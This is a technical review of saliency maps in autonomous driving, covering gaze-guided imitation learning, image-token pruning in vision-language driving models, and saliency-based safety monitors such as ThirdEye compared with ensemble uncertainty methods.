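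Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, kept this kind of loss but replaced the gaze data with the judgement of a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It lists the objects in a recorded drive and selects those that matter for the driver's action. The software turns them into a map g, and training penalises activity outside it:

$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\big\lVert(1-g)\odot\psi^2\big\rVert$$

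Here ψ is the network's last set of feature maps, enlarged to the size of the image. The penalty raises the loss for any activity where g is 0, but not where g is 1.

In closed-loop CARLA tests, the driving score rose with automatic saliency maps from 47.8 to 62.4 on routes used in training and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. The best method using real gaze data scored about two points lower, but the standard error was around three or four, so it is safer to conclude only that automatic maps did about as well as human gaze. All of these models drove poorly. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a driving score of 87 on the full version of the benchmark, though with different routes and a stronger expert to imitate.

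The kerb problem also affects this method, even though the car receives an unfiltered image. Gong and colleagues give a pedestrian on the sidewalk as an example of an object that should not affect driving. The vision-language model selects objects once for each stretch of video in which the set of objects stays the same, and they acknowledge that the map may not change if a pedestrian then enters the crosswalk. Training would then penalise the network for responding to that pedestrian when the car should brake.

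In *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another method again came close to matching human gaze. The researchers trained driving models by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and guided the models' attention towards predicted human gaze for only the first 500 training steps. The input images were already divided into object types, which removes much of the visual clutter. Across four CARLA scenarios with hidden pedestrians or vehicles, the average success rate was 75 per cent with human guidance, 56 per cent without guidance and 51 per cent with random maps. Class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that needs no human data, gave about 72 per cent. Directing attention to relevant objects clearly helped, but most of the benefit did not require human gaze data.

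Saliency maps have also been used earlier in training. *Mask What Matters* (2026) trains a network on unlabelled driving video with parts of the image hidden, and uses a motion or edge map to keep likely foreground regions visible more often. One of the maps first corrects for the camera's own motion, which makes the whole background appear to move.

*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) had a vision-language model name the most relevant object and point to its place in the image before planning a path. A person had marked such objects in 13 per cent of the training scenes. The model was tested on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans on recorded scenes for collisions, progress and comfort. Other road users move as recorded, whatever the car does. A model that reasoned in words alone scored 87.6, and one that also pointed scored 88.9. After further training by reinforcement learning,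 the scores rose to 90.2 and 91.1 respectively. *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-only model trained without human driving demonstrations, scored 94.8 on the same test, equal to the human driver.

*GGDriver* (2026) returns to something like the parallel path. The planner first processes the whole scene at low detail, in a step called the "glance". It then processes selected image blocks along each candidate path and uses the added detail to score the paths. This second step, the "gaze", selects blocks geometrically from the candidate path and the camera's position, without human eye data. Using every block for every path worked less well, because the paths then shared most of their evidence and were harder to tell apart. A pedestrian on the kerb may lie outside all the selected blocks, but the glance still covers that part of the image.

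## Dropping image regions in language-model-based driving systems

In driving systems built on large language models, engineers discard parts of the image mainly to save computing time, whereas the masks described so far were mostly meant to help a network drive better. Some of these driving systems are vision-language models, and others, called vision-language-action models, also output a path or controls. Both kinds feed image tokens and words into a single language model, and the image tokens usually far outnumber the words.

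### The arithmetic for six cameras

DriveMM, the vision-language model in several of the pruning studies, turns each camera image into 27 × 27 = 729 tokens. Six cameras around the car therefore produce 4,374 tokens at every moment. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons in each layer grows with the square of the number of tokens:

$$729^2\approx0.53\text{ million},\qquad 4374^2\approx19.1\text{ million}$$

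Six cameras require 36 times as many comparisons as one. Five frames from each of the six cameras, at the same level of detail, would produce 21,870 tokens and require 478 million comparisons.

Attention is only part of the computation, because the rest of each layer processes tokens one at a time. For a language model of DriveMM's size (8 billion parameters, 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token), a rough count for 4,374 tokens gives 61 trillion operations for this per-token work and 10 trillion for comparing tokens with each other. With five frames the two are much closer, at about 305 and 250 trillion. Removing 90 per cent of the image tokens from a single set of six images cuts the comparisons to 1 per cent but the per-token work only to 10 per cent. *Prune2Drive* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) puts the total computation that remains at 13.4 per cent.

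The saving in time is smaller still. A language model first processes its whole input at once (prefill), then decodes its answer one token at a time. *MVPruner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed DriveMM at 8.12 seconds per question on the DriveLM benchmark, including 1.97 seconds of prefill. Removing 90 per cent of the image tokens cut prefill to 0.40 seconds, about five times faster, but the whole answer still took 5.58 seconds. If prefill had taken no time and decoding had stayed the same, the overall speed-up would have been 8.12/(8.12 − 1.97) = 1.32. The measured speed-up was 1.45 because decoding also became a little faster.

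A driving model that outputs a short path instead of sentences spends less time decoding, so pruning should help it more. But *FlashDrive* (2026) finds that delay in such models comes from four stages (vision, prefill, reasoning and path refinement), each with its own kind of waste. It reached a 4.7-fold speed-up by combining several shortcuts, including reusing what consecutive frames share.

### Scoring the tokens

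Every pruning method scores each image token, and these scores form a saliency map on a coarse grid. FastV, a widely used general method, runs the first two layers with all the tokens, then discards the image tokens that received the least attention from the text. In *FastDriveVLA*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a driving model's text is usually short and fixed, so it offers little guidance about what matters in a particular scene.

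Prune2Drive scores tokens by how different they are from one another. It picks one token at random and then repeatedly adds the token farthest from everything already kept, where the distance between tokens a and b is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Suppose the first token shows asphalt, and the candidates are more asphalt at a distance of 0.02, sky at 0.5 and a cyclist at 0.7. The method keeps the cyclist next and the second piece of asphalt last. It would also keep a billboard at 0.8 before the cyclist, because distance measures how different a token is, not how relevant it is. The method keeps few tokens from large objects of a single colour, because those tokens resemble one another. The supplement to *Prune2Drive* (2026) shows this happening to an orange bus and three white vehicles.

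Prune2Drive also gives each camera its own budget. A search over 500 training examples looks for the shares α₁ to α₆ that maximise

$$R(\alpha)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i$$

where R measures how closely the model's answers match the reference answers and λ sets the price of keeping tokens. The budgets then stay fixed. Yang and colleagues found that most of the examples used in the search concerned the front and rear views, so the method kept too little when a question was about an object at the front left. MVPruner instead sets the budgets anew for each scene. Before the first layer it favours cameras with varied content, and before layer 16 it favours those that receive most attention from the instruction.

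For video, Sha, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ST-Prune*, add a score for motion and recency. For the token x at position p in frame t of T frames, it is

$$S(t,p)=\lVert x_{t,p}-\bar x_p\rVert^2+e^{2t/T}$$

where x̄ is the average token at that position over all the frames. The software rescales both terms before adding them. The first is large where the picture changes, and the second favours recent frames, which protects a red light that isn't moving. A further step lowers the score of tokens that have close matches in both neighbouring cameras.

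Motion is a difficult cue to use on a moving car. *ActPrune* (2026), a study of robots, notes that comparing pixels at fixed image positions becomes unreliable when the camera moves. ST-Prune compares learned features instead of pixels, but it also compares them at fixed positions. Roadside trees may therefore score as moving, while a car ahead at a constant distance hardly changes in the image.

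FastDriveVLA used automatic segmentation to label people, roads, vehicles, signs and barriers as foreground in 241,000 images. It then trained a small network to score image tokens so that a decoder could rebuild the foreground from the high-scoring tokens and the background from the low-scoring ones. Without having to rebuild the background, the network could have succeeded by giving every token a high score. The labels treat roadside trees as background, so a deer among them might get a low score until it reached the road.

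### Question-answering scores before and after

The next table shows results with 90 per cent of the image tokens removed. All the benchmarks consist of questions about recorded scenes, and scores on different benchmarks are not comparable. Yang and colleagues measured both overall speed-ups on DriveLM.

| Method | Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Prefill speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
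| Prune2Drive | DriveLM | 59.1 | 57.4 | 6.40× | 1.48× |
| Prune2Drive | DriveLMM-o1 | 74.2 | 68.3 | 2.64× | – |
| ST-Prune | DriveLM | 59.1 | 57.9 | – | – |
| ST-Prune | LingoQA | 70.8 | 65.2 | – | – |
| ST-Prune | NuInstruct | 28.4 | 27.8 | 2.95× | 2.84× |
| ST-Prune | OmniDrive | 64.4 | 64.5 | 2.47× | 1.98× |
| MVPruner | DriveLM | 59.1 | 58.2 | 4.97× | 1.45× |
| MVPruner | DriveLMM-o1 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 3.80× | 1.38× |
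| MVPruner | MAPLM | 72.2 | 68.3 | 3.95× | 2.69× |

The losses are small for such heavy pruning, but small differences between methods mean little. On DriveLMM-o1, where a language model grades the answers, Xiong and colleagues report 68.3 for their method and 65.3 for FastV. Yang and colleagues reran both and got 70.3 and 69.6, which shrank the gap from 3.0 points to 0.7.

The averages also make different kinds of error hard to see. ChatGPT's rating of the answers makes up 40 per cent of the DriveLM score, while accuracy, wording and the location of objects make up 20 per cent each. When FastV removed 90 per cent of the tokens, accuracy fell from 81 to 68 per cent, but ChatGPT's rating fell only from 65.4 to 63.5.

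This is much clearer on NuInstruct, because one of its scores, mean average precision, measures whether the model can locate objects. The full model scored 22.3. With a quarter of the tokens left, a diversity-based pruning method called DivPrune scored 0.0, although its caption score rose from 24.7 to 33.2. ST-Prune scored 24.3 for location with the same number of tokens and 19.7 with a tenth of them. A pruned model can evidently still describe a scene well when it can no longer locate the objects in it.

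ST-Prune's advantage depends partly on where in the system it removes tokens. It normally works inside the language model, whereas DivPrune works just before it. When Sha and colleagues moved ST-Prune to that earlier point, its NuInstruct average fell from 29.1 to 23.6, almost the same as DivPrune's 23.4. *Efficient Token Pruning for LLaDA-V* (2026) also supports later pruning. In that study, heavy pruning at layer 7 made a model describe things that weren't there, while pruning at layer 15 avoided this and still saved about 54 per cent of the computation.

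### Position bias in attention

Xiong and colleagues compared the tokens that different methods kept in the same scenes. FastV kept many near-duplicate tokens from the rear cameras and missed cars in the front view. The researchers attribute this to position bias, a tendency of attention to favour tokens late in the input sequence. The images enter the language model one after another, and attention favours the rear views because they come later.

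Their evidence for driving consists of example scenes, not counts for each camera, but measurements on ordinary images support their claim. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 8,910 examples, FastV kept tokens near the end of the sequence far more often than the rest. The paper suggests that this is why some elaborate methods do worse than choosing tokens at random, which covers the image evenly. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) found the same trend in FastV and two other attention-based methods. These methods also tended to keep blank padding, because padding produced extreme internal values that inflated its attention scores.

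Position bias can determine which image tokens are kept. Suppose a pedestrian in the front view should score 0.8 and a patch of road in the rear view should score 0.5, but their positions multiply the first score by 0.5 and the second by 1. The pedestrian then scores 0.4 and the road 0.5, so if only one token can be kept, the system drops the pedestrian. Reversing the camera order would reverse the result, even in the same scene.

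This matters much less in an unpruned model, where a token with a low weight in layer 2 is still there for layer 16 to use. Pruning removes the token permanently. Early attention is also a poor guide to the task. Yang and colleagues asked questions that named a camera and checked which camera's tokens received the most attention from the text. The match with the named camera was poor in the early layers and best in the middle ones. Early-layer attention weights are therefore a risky filter, whether or not they reflect what causes the car's output.

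Attention weights can still be useful as a training signal. *SToRM* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) runs the full model during training and teaches a small network to predict the attention weights of the model's last layer. During driving, the small network picks the important tokens and the system merges the others into them. A bad score does less damage than it would in FastV because the weights come from the end of a complete pass and merging preserves some of the information in low-scoring tokens.

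### From answers to driving

FastDriveVLA tests path planning, which is closer to driving than answering questions about a scene. Its open-loop test uses 6,019 samples from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The model plans a path for the next three seconds, and the test compares that path with the recorded one and checks for collisions with recorded objects.

| Image tokens kept | Distance from recorded path (cm) | Collision rate (%) |
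|---|---|---|
| 3,249 (all) | 31.83 | 0.24 |
| 2,436 | 31.80 | 0.26 |
| 1,624 | 32.10 | 0.25 |
| 812 | 32.64 | 0.29 |

When the model kept a quarter of the tokens, the collision rate rose from 0.24 to 0.29 per cent. On 6,019 samples that is about three more collisions, too few to distinguish from chance, and Cao and colleagues warn that the measure is noisy. Because driving is safety-critical, they recommend removing only half the tokens and did not test beyond 75 per cent, whereas the question-answering studies removed up to 90 per cent.

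The carmaker XPENG, which developed FastDriveVLA with Peking University, announced a 7.5-fold reduction in computing load and said the method lets AI "drive like a human" by focusing on essential information. The figure is accurate, but it refers to the number of arithmetic operations at the 75 per cent setting. Prefill became 3.7 times faster and decoding 1.3 times faster. The announcement omits the collision rate.

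There is less closed-loop evidence. Kim and colleagues tested SToRM on LangAuto, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator in which a model follows directions given in everyday language. *LMDrive* (2023) introduced the benchmark, whose driving score again combines route completion with infractions. SToRM matched the performance of using all the tokens with up to 30 times less computation. This is the best evidence here that a model can drive with far fewer tokens, though it applies to merging tokens, not simply deleting them.

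*VLDrive* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used CARLA, and improved on earlier driving scores by 7.6 to 16.8 per cent with a model that learns which tokens to drop. During training, the model must rebuild the dropped tokens from the ones it kept, which discourages it from dropping tokens it cannot recover. The model adds a memory of earlier frames and a new way of attending to instructions, so the overall gain doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

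A system can also shorten its input without discarding regions. *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (2025) encodes the images from all the cameras into a shared three-dimensional representation with fewer tokens. In a closed-loop simulator built from recorded drives, a model using this representation left the road slightly less often than one using 160 tokens per image. Counting departures from the road provides little evidence about how the model handles pedestrians.

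Xiong and colleagues call the lack of closed-loop tests a key limitation of their work, and Sha and colleagues also leave such tests to future work. Yang and colleagues tested only question answering. So Prune2Drive, ST-Prune and MVPruner have not been tested in a system that is controlling a car.

### Small, rare and distant hazards

Prune2Drive, ST-Prune, MVPruner and FastDriveVLA report averages over whole benchmarks or types of question. None breaks its main results down by the size, distance or rarity of hazards. VLDrive reports results for "tiny", "short" and "long" distances, but these are route lengths.

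Sha and colleagues come closest to a test with a single example, in which a vehicle approaches from the back right. The vehicle appears in only one of the model's 30 input images (six cameras, five frames). With DivPrune and another general method, VisPruner, the model answered that there was no risk. With a third, PACT, it marked the entire front view as the hazard. It located the vehicle only with ST-Prune, drawing a box that overlaps the true one by about 90 per cent. DivPrune had kept some tokens near the vehicle, so keeping part of a hazard does not guarantee that the model will detect it. The vehicle's true box fills 23 per cent of the image it appears in, although Sha and colleagues describe the vehicle as small.

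A distant pedestrian is far smaller. Suppose a camera with a 65-degree view takes an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels, and the software squeezes it into DriveMM's 27 × 27 grid. Each token then covers about 59 by 33 pixels. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 50 metres away, is 43 pixels high and 13 wide, and so touches two or three tokens and fills about a fifth of their width. If the pedestrian touches two tokens and the system keeps a tenth of all tokens at random, the chance that at least one of the two survives is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. Neighbouring tokens may also carry some trace of the pedestrian, because the image encoder mixes information between them. A good score should do much better than chance, but nobody has measured how much better.

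The loss would barely change an average score. If the answer to one question in 200 depends on such a pedestrian, a pruned model could get all of those questions wrong and lose at most half a percentage point of accuracy. To detect the loss, researchers would have to group hazards by size and distance, and compare the full and pruned models on each group while they drive.

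## Experiments that feed saliency maps to a safety monitor

A safety monitor runs alongside the driving model and warns when the model's output may be unsafe, so that the car can slow down or ask a person to take over. The simplest monitor compares the camera image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image looks unfamiliar. But road scenes vary in many ways that don't matter for driving. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) gives the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs as examples. A monitor that checks the whole image may raise an alarm over a new shop sign. If its designers loosen it enough to accept any sign, it may also accept a road that the model can't handle.

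Chen, Yoon and Shao proposed giving the monitor the driving network's saliency map instead of the image. If the network has learned to ignore clouds and signs, they should appear dark in the map. The monitor then only has to check whether the road features resemble those in its training data.

### Rebuilding familiar maps

The team trained a PilotNet-type steering network and computed a VisualBackProp map of 60 by 160 pixels for each training image. They then used the maps to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. This one compressed the 9,600 pixels into a layer of 16 numbers. Sixteen numbers cannot describe every possible picture, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild the kinds of map it was trained on. An unfamiliar map comes out blurred, and the monitor raises an alarm when the rebuilt map differs too much from the original.

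An earlier monitor for a model race car, built by Richter and Roy, measured this difference by the mean squared error of the pixels. Chen and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM) instead. For a small patch x of the map and its reconstruction y, leaving out two constants that prevent division by zero, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

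Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ with both subscripts is the covariance of the two patches. The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no correspondence. Suppose x is a row of four pixels across the edge of a lane line, with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6:

| Reconstruction | Pixel values | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter copy | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
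| Noisy copy | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Flat grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

The grey row has lost the edge, yet it has the same squared error as the brighter copy, which keeps the edge intact. Chen and colleagues show the same effect on a road image. A brightened copy and a noisy copy had nearly equal squared errors (90.6 and 91.7), but their SSIM scores were 0.98 and 0.64.

The monitor was trained on the Udacity dataset, which contains over 45,000 images from real driving in Mountain View, California. It was tested on 500 further images from that dataset and 500 from a model car on an indoor track. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the Udacity images and almost 0 for the indoor ones, and the monitor flagged every indoor image.

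The separation is very clean, but a Californian road and an indoor track are easy to tell apart. It is also unclear how much the saliency maps contributed. With squared error, maps separated the two datasets better than raw images did, and switching to SSIM improved the separation further. The paper has no test of SSIM on raw images, which might have worked nearly as well as SSIM on saliency maps.

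When the team added random noise to the Udacity images, the gap between familiar and altered images was much smaller because the maps still contained the lane markings. Whether the monitor should have raised an alarm depends on whether the noise disturbed the steering, which the 2019 method does not test. It measures how unfamiliar a map is, and a network can steer correctly on an unfamiliar road or badly on a familiar one.

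### Predicting the steering error

In 2020, Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, trained a monitor to predict the size of the steering error directly. If p(x) is the predicted steering angle for image x and y is the human driver's angle, the monitor's target is

$$n(x)=|y-p(x)|$$

The monitor receives the VisualBackProp map and the ten numbers that enter the steering network's last layer. The numbers add information about the steering decision, which the map lacks because VisualBackProp leaves out the steering head. With both inputs, the monitor can learn which steering decisions normally accompany which maps. If the map shows a lane curving left but the ten numbers resemble those for a hard right turn, the monitor should predict a large error.

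A well-trained steering network makes few large errors for the monitor to learn from, so the team produced some artificially. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by a small fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss J:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\right)$$

A person may not notice the change, but thousands of tiny changes that shift the output in the same direction add up. In one example, an ε of 0.001 moved the predicted steering from 0 to 26 degrees. The team trained the monitor on both ordinary images and images altered with an ε of 0.02, but trained the steering network only on the ordinary ones.

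Chen and colleagues first tested whether the monitor could distinguish whole datasets from one another. They used the Udacity images, another set of real driving images from Comma.ai, and images from their own indoor track. These three datasets give six pairs of training and test sets. For comparison, they ran autoencoders on raw images and on saliency maps. Most methods flagged either every image from the other dataset or none, and the new monitor did about as well as the best of them. Chen and colleagues describe these datasets as relatively easy to tell apart.

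An autoencoder trained on raw Udacity images missed the indoor images because they are plainer than real roads and so easier to reconstruct. Saliency maps did not always help. After training on Comma.ai, a variational autoencoder (one that learns a probability distribution over its compressed codes) flagged all of the indoor images when given raw images but only 5 per cent when given saliency maps.

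Images altered by the gradient method were a harder test. The autoencoders gave altered and ordinary images similar scores, and using saliency maps reduced the overlap without removing it. The error-predicting monitor separated the two groups well, but it had been trained on examples produced by the same perturbation method. When the team left those examples out of training, it separated the groups less well. The result therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a kind of disturbance it was trained on, but it is weak evidence about other kinds.

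A test with brighter images is more informative, because the training procedure did not include brightness changes. As the team washed out the images, the way strong sunlight might, both the steering error and the monitor's predicted error grew. The autoencoders' scores hardly changed. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of disturbance.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained PilotNet on 54,000 frames, then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from its VisualBackProp saliency maps. They counted an error of more than five degrees as a failure and measured how many failures the second network caught. For comparison, they trained another version of the second network on camera images.

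| Steering-wheel angle | Failures caught from maps (%) | Failures caught from camera images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42 | 18 |
| 30–60° | 56 | 51 |
| 60–90° | 68 | 68 |

Maps helped most when the steering angle was small and made no difference in the sharpest turns. The percentages are hard to interpret, though, because the table doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 42 per cent of frames would also catch 42 per cent of failures. The monitor trained on maps may have recognised failures better or just raised more alarms. Mohseni and colleagues also found that it predicted the size of the steering error more accurately, which supports the first explanation.

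Detection may have risen from gentle to sharp turns because a monitor could catch many failures just by recognising sharp turns. This PilotNet had no navigation data, so it could not predict which road the driver would take at an intersection, and its errors grew with the steering angle.

### ThirdEye

The monitors that predict steering errors need examples of bad steering, and nobody can collect examples of every way a car might fail. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor that learns only from normal driving. It works in four steps:

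1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for each frame, using 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. Reduce the map to a single score.
3. Take the highest score in a window of about one second.
4. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold, which the team sets so that about 5 per cent of windows from normal driving would exceed it.

The experiments used three ways of scoring a map. The heatmap average is the average brightness of the map. The heatmap derivative is the average change from one map to the next, on the assumption that rapidly changing maps indicate an unsure network. The reconstruction loss is the error a variational autoencoder makes when it tries to rebuild the map, much as in the 2019 monitor.

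The reasoning behind these scores is not entirely convincing. Stocco and colleagues expect maps to become dimmer and more scattered when the network drives badly, which should lower the heatmap average, but the alarm goes off when a score is too high. The heatmap average caught most failures anyway, so the maps were apparently brighter before a failure. The formula for the heatmap derivative also has a weakness. For a map h with N cells, it is

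$$D_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{t,i}-h_{t-1,i}\right)$$

If a bright spot moves from a lane line to a tree, one cell might fall from 0.8 to 0.2 while another rises from 0.2 to 0.8. These differences cancel when averaged, so the score is 0 even though the network's focus has shifted to the tree. The paper describes its scores as always positive, so the software presumably takes absolute values at some point. If it does so before averaging, the shift produces a score above 0.

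The tests used a PilotNet-type network that drove laps at 30 miles per hour in the Udacity simulator. The car left the track 349 times. About a third of these failures happened in darkness, rain, fog or snow, after the network had trained only in sunshine. The rest came from 20 deliberately damaged networks driving in sunshine. Some had trained on wrong labels or with a badly chosen learning rate.

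The next table gives the averages over all tests. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. SelfOracle is an earlier monitor that uses a variational autoencoder on raw camera images.

| Monitor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, heatmap average | 55 | 89 | 83 |
| ThirdEye, heatmap derivative | 44 | 99 | 85 |
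| ThirdEye, reconstruction loss | 44 | 96 | 85 |
| SelfOracle | 31 | 86 | 57 |

F3 combines precision P and recall R into one number that gives much more weight to recall, because a missed failure can kill someone while a false alarm is usually only an annoyance:

$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

A precision of 44 per cent and a recall of 99 per cent give an F3 of 88 per cent. (The table shows 85 because Stocco and colleagues calculated F3 for each test and then averaged the results.) Swapping precision and recall would lower F3 to 47 per cent. A high F3 can therefore hide many false alarms, and here more than half of the alarms were false.

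The paper's headline figure of 98 per cent is the heatmap derivative's recall three seconds before a failure. The results for the damaged networks are the best argument for using saliency maps. These networks drove in sunshine, so the camera images looked normal until the car began to leave its usual path. A monitor that receives only images therefore has little evidence of a fault, whereas the maps come from the faulty network itself. The heatmap derivative predicted all of these failures, and SelfOracle predicted 74 per cent.

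The heatmap derivative's recall fell only from 100 per cent one second before a failure to 98 per cent three seconds before. A sign that the car is about to leave the road should normally be weaker further in advance. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the damaged networks are relatively uncertain all the time. If so, the monitor may detect that a network is faulty but not predict when it will fail. The threshold also came from laps driven by the undamaged network, so a damaged network's maps could look unusual simply because they came from a different network.

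### The 2024 comparison with uncertainty methods

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested ThirdEye, which two of them had helped develop, against methods that estimate uncertainty without saliency maps. Deep ensembles gave the best results. An ensemble consists of several steering networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, and the monitor measures how much their steering angles disagree. If five networks predict 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 degrees, the average is 2.4 and the variance is 0.24. If they predict −8, −2, 3, 7 and 12 degrees, the average is still 2.4, but the monitor raises an alarm because the variance is 48.

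They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network many times, switching off a different random set of its units each time. The table shows averages over the same three groups of tests (severe weather and lighting, milder weather, and damaged networks).

| Monitor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F3 (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, heatmap derivative | 24 | 88 | 66 | – |
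| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 12.8 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 76 | 13.6 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 90 | 2.5 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 94 | 17.7 |

ThirdEye predicted most failures, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. An ensemble of five networks predicted more failures and raised far fewer false alarms.

ThirdEye took 105 times as long per image as the ensembles. If the comparison is with the ensemble of five, ThirdEye took about 0.26 seconds per image, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 3.5 metres in that time. The team ran everything on a CPU, and a GPU would be faster. Much of the time goes to SmoothGrad's repeated passes, so a monitor that used VisualBackProp would be far faster.

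ThirdEye's F3 had been 85 in its original test. A change in the time windows may explain part of the drop. The earlier study treated 15 frames as one second, but different computers had recorded the simulations at different frame rates. At 10 frames per second, 15 frames last a second and a half, and at 30 they last half a second. Grewal and colleagues used the actual frame rate of each simulation. They describe doing this for all three groups of tests in one passage but mention only severe weather in another.

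SelfOracle's score rose instead, from 57 to 75 overall and from 33 to 92 in severe weather. Its alarm threshold had also changed, and the number of failures had fallen from 349 to 265. These changes were enough to reverse the order of the two monitors, so a difference of a few F3 points between any two methods should be given little weight. The ensembles' lead is larger, but that comparison has complications too. Grewal and colleagues chose the threshold level that worked best for each monitor on these tests, which inflates all the scores. They also had to train new steering networks for the uncertainty methods, while ThirdEye and SelfOracle used the earlier ones.

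ThirdEye also outperformed SelfOracle on damaged networks, with an F3 score of 84 against 57. The maps therefore seem to contain useful information about faults in the network, but the ensembles again did better, with scores of 93 to 95.

### Shared blind spots

Chen and colleagues' case for saliency maps depends on the driving network having learned what matters. The map leaves out a cloud because the network's deeper layers do not respond to it. If those layers also fail to respond to an overturned trailer, the map will leave that out too.

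Let x be an image of an empty road and x′ an image of the same road with a trailer across it. If the network ignores the trailer, its saliency maps M(x) and M(x′) are the same, and so are the monitor's scores g:

$$M(x)=M(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(M(x))=g(M(x'))$$

The monitor receives identical input for the empty road and the blocked road, so if it classifies the first as familiar, it must classify the second as familiar too. Better training of the monitor can't change this. The same blind spot causes the car to drive towards the trailer and the monitor to give no warning.

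The two maps would rarely be identical. For instance, the trailer might cover part of a lane line and leave a gap in the map. The monitor could respond to that gap, but it would be detecting the trailer only through its effect on the lane line. A trailer just beyond the visible markings might leave no gap.

A monitor that uses the camera image at least has the trailer in its input, but it may still fail to detect it. In a 60 by 160 image, a distant trailer might cover 6 by 8 pixels. If an autoencoder gets each of those pixels wrong by 0.5, the mean squared error rises by 48 × 0.25 / 9,600 = 0.00125, and an unusual cloud could easily raise it more. Giving a monitor both the image and the map seems a sensible compromise, but Chen's, Mohseni's and Stocco's teams do not report testing such a monitor.

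The driving network also determines which saliency maps the monitor treats as normal. If the network steers by a roadside fence, the fence will be bright in its maps throughout the training route. A monitor trained on these maps would treat the bright fence as normal, and would probably raise an alarm only after someone moved the fence. That alarm could still prevent an accident, but the network's reliance on the fence would go undetected until then.

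Mohseni and colleagues argue that a monitor trained to predict a driving network's failures cannot learn the network's weaknesses and blind spots if the network is highly accurate, presumably because it makes too few errors to learn from. They therefore computed their saliency maps from a deliberately undertrained network. This network makes plenty of errors, but a better one may fail in different ways, and the monitor would have no examples of those failures.

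The experiments from 2019 to 2024 provide little evidence about blind spots, because their deliberate disturbances affected the whole image or the whole network. Switching to another dataset, adding noise, brightness or snow, and damaging the network's training are all likely to disturb the saliency map. A direct test would place one unfamiliar object on an otherwise ordinary road and record whether the monitor reacts. The simulator tests of ThirdEye counted only departures from the track, so they could not show how it handles obstacles.

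Ensembles can have this problem too. Fifty networks trained on the same images may all miss the trailer and output the same steering angle. Their different starting weights make this less likely than with one network, but cannot make up for something missing from the training data.

### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Recent driving monitors have mostly stopped using saliency maps, though they still use the driving model's internal values. *XMutant* (2025) uses the maps before deployment to help find unusual inputs that make a network fail. *EvoEye* (2026) compares a new driving monitor with SelfOracle and two rule-based methods, but not with any monitor based on saliency maps. Attention is still used for models that turn images and instructions into actions, as in *OGAM* (2026).

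Some new monitors look for objects that a detector has missed. *TRIM* (2026) calls such a miss a silent failure, because the planner receives no sign that anything is wrong. It computes simple statistics from a lidar-based detector's internal activations over time, and presents the result as a warning signal that takes little compute but cannot guarantee safety by itself. *LFA* (2026) combines features from several layers of a camera-based detector and outperforms monitors that use only one. Using several layers may reduce blind spots a little, since an early layer can respond to an object that later layers ignore. VisualBackProp would lose that response when it multiplies the early layer's map by the deeper ones.

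Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, monitor end-to-end driving models that keep separate tokens for other road users, the car itself and the road layout. Their monitor gives each token a risk score ℓ and combines the N scores so that a single dangerous token can stand out:

$$g=\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n}\right)$$

If 99 tokens score 0 and one scores 6, the ordinary average is 0.06, but this formula gives 1.6. ThirdEye's heatmap average would dilute a small hazard much as the ordinary average does.

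The team tested the monitor in closed-loop CARLA simulations with three driving models. They counted collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route, and checked whether the monitor gave a warning in the two seconds before each event. The thresholds allowed false alarms on at most 5 per cent of frames.

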